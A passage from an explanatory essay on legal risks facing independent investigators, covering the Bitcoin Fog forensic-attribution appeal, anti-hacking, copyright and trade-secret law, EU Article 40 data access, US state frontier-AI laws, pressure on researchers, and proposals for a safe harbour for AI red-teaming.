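On 12 March 2024, the jury convicted Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy, money laundering, running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and breaking the District of Columbia's law on money transmitters. The court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. He argued on appeal that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in the district and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*).

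At the hearing in May 2026, one judge questioned the internet records more sharply than the clustering. The government's expert had concluded that the same person "likely" used both sets of accounts. The judge asked how often overlaps in such records occur by chance, for example among people who share a VPN, and found no answer in the trial record. "There's just no framework for a likely conclusion," the judge said, adding that the *Daubert* test was meant to stop experts from listing facts and then calling a conclusion likely.

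The appeals court upheld the conviction later in 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service was sufficiently reliable and that prosecutors had adequately tied his conduct to the district.

Other courts have accepted this kind of analysis. Schwinger describes a fraud case in which a federal appeal court approved evidence from CipherTrace, the company whose expert had criticised Reactor. In another case, a judge excluded an expert who could not name any tool he had used to review blockchain transactions, but the judge objected to his lack of experience rather than to the method.

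### The cost to everyone else on the ledger

A wrong attribution can harm someone before a trial tests it. To search a person's email or seize their money, US investigators need only probable cause, a lower standard than the one for expert evidence at trial. In 2021, the magistrate judge Zia Faruqui granted a warrant to search several email accounts after considering whether tracing software was reliable enough to support it (Faruqui 2022, *In re Search Multiple Email Accounts*). The government seized about $350,000 in cash from accounts connected with Sterlingov, as well as cryptocurrency. He said he had earned the money legally, but the court kept it from him because it had passed through Bitcoin Fog.

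If software wrongly placed Anna's address in a mixer's cluster, her money could look as if it had passed through the mixer. She might not learn why an exchange or the police were interested in her, since companies such as Chainalysis do not publish all their clusters. Even if she found out, she would have to show that a payment made years earlier involved a stranger. Cautious clustering reduces this danger but misses more criminals. That is a reasonable choice, but without a recorded false-positive rate, no one can tell whether a company has made it.

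Correct attributions can also harm privacy. Nakamoto warned in 2008 that once somebody identifies the owner of one key, linked payments may reveal the rest of that person's transactions. Normally, only the customer, the bank and authorities with a legal reason can see a bank statement. On a public ledger, a criminal or a curious employer can try the same methods as the police. Because the ledger is permanent, better methods can later expose payments that seemed private when people made them. Police also cannot cluster only suspects' addresses, because they need to know which other addresses belong to exchanges, shops and ordinary users.

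Some people use mixers to avoid this exposure, and the court acknowledged that doing so for privacy is legal. Of the roughly $336 million that passed through Bitcoin Fog, the government traced about $78 million, or 23 per cent, to darknet markets. The rest may have included money from other crimes, but some presumably belonged to people who did not want strangers to read their finances. At the appeal hearing, a judge suggested that every deposit, whatever its source, advanced the money laundering conspiracy because a larger pool hid the criminals' coins better. Customers with honest reasons for using a mixer may therefore find their money treated as part of the crime.

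## The legal risks that investigators run

The investigators who traced payments through Bitcoin Fog could demand records from exchanges. Journalists and academics cannot, and their methods can get them sued. Researchers usually break a website's terms of service when they open test accounts under false names or collect its pages automatically. Depending on what else they do, they may also face claims under computer crime, copyright and trade secret laws.

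### False accounts and computer crime

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. For decades, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms could violate the act.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to audit recruitment websites such as LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor. They would post invented jobs, create profiles of invented job seekers, and test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the candidates. They would label each posting and profile as fictitious, but the sites' terms still prohibited false accounts. In 2016, before running the audit, they and several others sued the government, arguing that the law restricted their freedom of speech. A senior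 Justice Department official testified that he did not expect a prosecution in such a case, but would not rule one out.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the planned audit would not be a crime. The court treated hacking as the computer equivalent of trespass. It reasoned that anyone may visit the public part of the internet, and that a page becomes private only behind a real barrier, such as a password. Terms of service are not enough, because they are long, seldom read and easy to change. Making it a crime to break them would risk turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". Because the court found that the audit would not be a crime, it did not need to rule on free speech.

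After the decision, a company could still bring a civil suit, and it might be able to withdraw a researcher's permission by sending a letter telling them to stop. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) also pointed out that the ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

The Supreme Court considered the scope of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had searched police databases for personal gain (National Law Review, 2020). The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, told the court in a brief that restrictive terms of service discouraged people from testing websites for discrimination. In June 2021 the court ruled for the officer by six votes to three. Using what the majority called a "gates-up-or-down" approach, it held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to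 them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

By this test, an auditor who fills in a lender's public application form goes through an open gate, while one who borrows an employee's password to read the lender's files does not. The test is harder to apply to a researcher who returns under another name after a company has banned them, because the Supreme Court expressly declined to say whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

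In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough by itself to justify federal charges. Wilson and Mislove had planned to do almost exactly that. But a later administration can change the policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

### Letters, lawsuits and closed accounts

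Facebook stopped an investigation in 2021 without suing anybody. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, which copied the ads they saw on Facebook and the company's explanation of why it had shown them each ad. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. The following August it closed their accounts, which also cut them off from data they were using for other studies.

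Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers said these people were advertisers, whose names appear on their advertisements anyway. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' own posts or information about their friends. Facebook's explanation therefore looks weak, but the company never had to defend it in court because its terms let it close the accounts.

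A company can also end access for all researchers at once. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers who lose such tools have more reason to scrape (collect pages automatically), and so to break the terms of service.

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group that had scraped X for reports criticising it for tolerating hateful and false posts. X claimed that the scraping broke its terms and had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). Advertisers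 had left because of the reports' content, not because of the scraping. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the dismissal in *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. It had argued in the case that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover money for reputational damage. But the ruling does not make scraping lawful, and a company that can show a different kind of loss, such as the cost of overloaded servers, has a better claim. In 2022, LinkedIn won a ruling that the analytics firm hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, even though an appeals court had found that collecting public profiles probably was not hacking. X appealed the dismissal.

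A company can do a lot of damage with a lawsuit even if it eventually loses. X also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, which had reported that advertisements from large brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. X objected partly to the method, alleging that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the feed until it got the pairings it wanted. This is a fair criticism of a test account if the report suggests that ordinary users see the same thing, but other researchers could have made it in public. Instead, X sued in Texas, Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an American appeals court allowed the foreign cases to continue because Media Matters had waited too long to object. The group said it had already spent millions of dollars on its defence.

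### Copyright and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so the section can apply to people who examine it, even if they never copy anything unlawfully. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of 400 test queries as a separate act, an auditor could owe up to $1 million.

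The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. One covers good-faith security research, but only on lawfully acquired devices or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. It therefore helps someone who buys a voting machine and takes it apart, but not someone who studies a language model on a company's servers without permission.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. Opponents objected that the wording was too broad and could cover products as unrelated as Blu-ray players. They also said the researchers had not shown which technical measures they needed to bypass, and that Congress was still working on AI policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported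 the request. It thought the section did not apply to most of the planned research but might apply to certain prompts, and it believed academics who said the law was discouraging them.

The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Register considered the research important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have helped a researcher whose account a company had closed.

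This reasoning also gave the researchers some protection. According to Alger (2024) in *Security Magazine*, the Copyright Office said that common techniques for testing AI do not violate the section. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that this is not an exemption. Researchers who break encryption to look for bias rather than security flaws probably still violate the section, and any AI researcher may still be at risk under the anti-hacking law.

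The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Register intends to renew every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and will therefore need new evidence. The Office has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

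Section 1201 may also be used to restrict scraping. In 2025 Reddit and Google both sued SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results, under Section 1201 for getting around measures that block automated visitors. If courts accept that such a block is a digital lock, researchers who scrape public pages could face the same claim. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) points out that researchers and journalists need automated tools to check facts and gauge public opinion because there is too much material online for people to read themselves.

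### Trade secrets and the small print

Trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but only against people who get it by improper means, such as theft or bribery. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means. An EU directive of the same year allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession.

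However, the directive adds the condition that the person must be free of any legally valid duty not to acquire the secret. Terms of service can create such a duty, so a customer who clicks "I agree" on terms that forbid reverse engineering may lose a freedom the law would otherwise give them. US law has no such condition. Breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering is at least a breach of contract there, but courts have not settled whether it also makes reverse engineering an improper way to acquire the secret.

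If an investigator breaches a contract, the company can usually close the account and claim whatever loss it can prove. If the investigator misuses a trade secret, the company can also ask a court to stop publication and sue others who knowingly use the information. That is why OpenAI's permission was so valuable to the team that recovered the last layer of two of its models. The researchers who decompiled Ethereum programs faced less risk of breaching a contract because they never had to agree to a company's terms.

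The EU's software directive lets a lawful user observe and test a program while running it to work out the ideas behind it, even if the licence forbids it. But this right belongs to someone with a copy of the program. An API customer receives only the program's output, so it is doubtful whether the right applies to most commercial language models.

The scale of data collection can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US case about a website that quoted life-insurance prices, the defendants used a program to collect millions of quotes. Anyone could look up a price, but an appeals court ruled in 2020 that taking so many could still be improper, because no person could have collected them by hand. An audit that sends a lender 800 applications is far smaller, but a company could make a similar argument about the scale of distillation.

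The two systems also differ in how they protect people who publish evidence of wrongdoing. The EU directive protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest, and journalists exercising freedom of expression. The American act protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but not those who publish it in a newspaper.

### Europe's right to ask for data

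These rules determine what investigators can do without a company's help. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges some companies to help them. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook and TikTok.

Researchers can apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts and share counts. They do not have to work for a university, so non-profit groups can qualify too. All applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data safe.

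Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to request data that platforms do not publish, such as the results of internal experiments on a recommender. For this they must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or what platforms do about them. A request goes through four stages:

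1. The researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, which is often Ireland, or to the regulator in their own country, which gives a first opinion.
2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide whether the researchers qualify and really need the data.
3. If it agrees, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.
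4. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the objection.

Requesting access can take about five months, which is too long to study an election campaign while it is going on. But researchers do not have to persuade the company that their question is worth asking, and a trade secret is a reason to look for another form of access, not to refuse the request outright.

The law's first results have been mixed. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Boutopoulou, who led the research for a British task force on the subject, wrote in September 2026 that the law's early use had shown how difficult it is for researchers to get working access to data, even when they are legally entitled to it.

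On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. One of the three grounds was that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two were that the paid blue badge misled users about whether X had verified an account, and that X's public archive of advertisements was slow and left out important information. X challenged the decision in court. The Commission treated a ban on scraping as part of the offence, which is almost the opposite of the view X's lawyers took in California when they relied on the same kind of ban to sue the CCDH.

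### What American states require instead

No federal law in the United States gives researchers a comparable right. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with support from both parties, is before the Senate again, Boutopoulou notes. Some states have meanwhile passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but these rely on disclosure by the companies. California's law, in force since January 2026, is a good example:

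| | EU, Article 40 | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The largest platforms and search engines | Developers of models trained with the most computing power; the main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million |
| What they must provide | Data that researchers request | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents |
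| Who receives it | Researchers who qualify | The public, and for incidents a state emergency office |
| Who chooses the questions | The researchers, with a regulator's approval for unpublished data | The law, with much of the detail left to the company |
| Maximum penalty | 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation |

New York's law is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Neither state gives outsiders a right to test a model or inspect a company's records. An earlier version of the California bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. California developers can also redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the type of material removed and give the reason. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, so it has helped insiders more than outside investigators.

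The two systems also have different gaps. Article 40 offers little to someone examining a language model sold through an API, and neither system helps someone auditing an ordinary lender.

### Researchers under pressure

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research included a survey of its members in *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published on 27 October 2026. Of the AI researchers who answered, 72 per cent said a lack of transparency from AI developers was a major barrier to their work. Among all respondents, 55 per cent said their personal safety was getting worse. The Coalition also describes cuts in government funding and AI companies' aggressive demands for documents from small non-profits.

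These percentages are weak evidence about researchers in general, though they fit the cases of Facebook and X. The Coalition campaigns for access to data and for funding of such research, so its members may be more likely than other researchers to have had trouble with companies, and members who had trouble may have been more likely to respond. The Coalition's announcement also does not give the number of respondents.

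The US government has become another source of pressure. In May 2025 it announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the fine on X, it used this policy against five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others, including Imran Ahmed, the head of the CCDH, worked for non-profit groups that study or oppose online abuse and disinformation. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

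The government argues that such people pressed American companies to suppress lawful speech. Some of them did campaign for platforms to remove more posts or for advertisers to leave, which people may reasonably object to. But a foreign academic who merely measures how a feed treats political posts can't be sure the government will treat them differently, particularly after the State Department told its consulates that same month to check visa applicants' careers for work on misinformation and content moderation. The Coalition reports that researchers have since won interim rulings in American courts against visa cancellations.

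### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise, in a law or a company's policy, that people who follow certain rules will not face legal action. Security researchers already have some protection of this kind, because many companies run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders for reporting flaws and agree not to sue them. The legal scholar Elazari Bar On proposed around 2018 that companies do the same for biased or deceptive algorithms, but expected that it would be years before a "bias bug" cost a company as much as a large data breach. Twitter tried the idea in 2021 with a small competition to find bias in the program that cropped users' pictures. The winner showed that the program was biased towards faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned.

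In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies to commit to not suing researchers who act in good faith and not closing their accounts. The second commitment is just as important, since a company's automatic filters can flag a test for dangerous answers as misuse. A year later, Longpre and another group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI, and a centre that would pass each report to every company affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so reporting it to only one developer leaves the other models vulnerable.

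Companies have reasonable objections. The first concerns privacy. In 2014 a Cambridge University psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz, and his company passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people had installed his app, but it also gathered information about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. The second objection concerns security, because a collection of prompts that make a model describe how to build a weapon is dangerous if it leaks. Companies also fear that competitors or criminals will claim to be researchers if caught.

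These objections justify attaching conditions to a safe harbour rather than refusing one. A rule based on a person's job would have protected Kogan, who had academic credentials, but a rule about conduct would not, because he took data about people who had never agreed and passed the data on for another purpose. Wilson and Mislove, by contrast, planned to label their fake profiles, limit the load on the websites and pay any fees. A safe harbour could require precautions like these, along with secure storage and a private report to the company before investigators publish anything dangerous.

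Vetting is harder to arrange. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. The independent body could keep the names secret so that a company cannot recognise its auditors, and confirm that someone is a registered researcher only if the company closes that person's account or threatens to sue.

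The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they admit, provided that the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings to cause harm. The code is voluntary, and companies decide whom to admit. The British task force wants a safe harbour in law for scraping in the public interest, and clearer official guidance in the meantime.

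A law would protect researchers more broadly than a company's promise not to sue. If X made such a promise, the people whose posts a researcher collected could still sue, as could another company whose software the researcher examined, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. A law could prevent all these actions, but only in the country that passed it, and X's suits against Media Matters show how easily a company can sue in another country.
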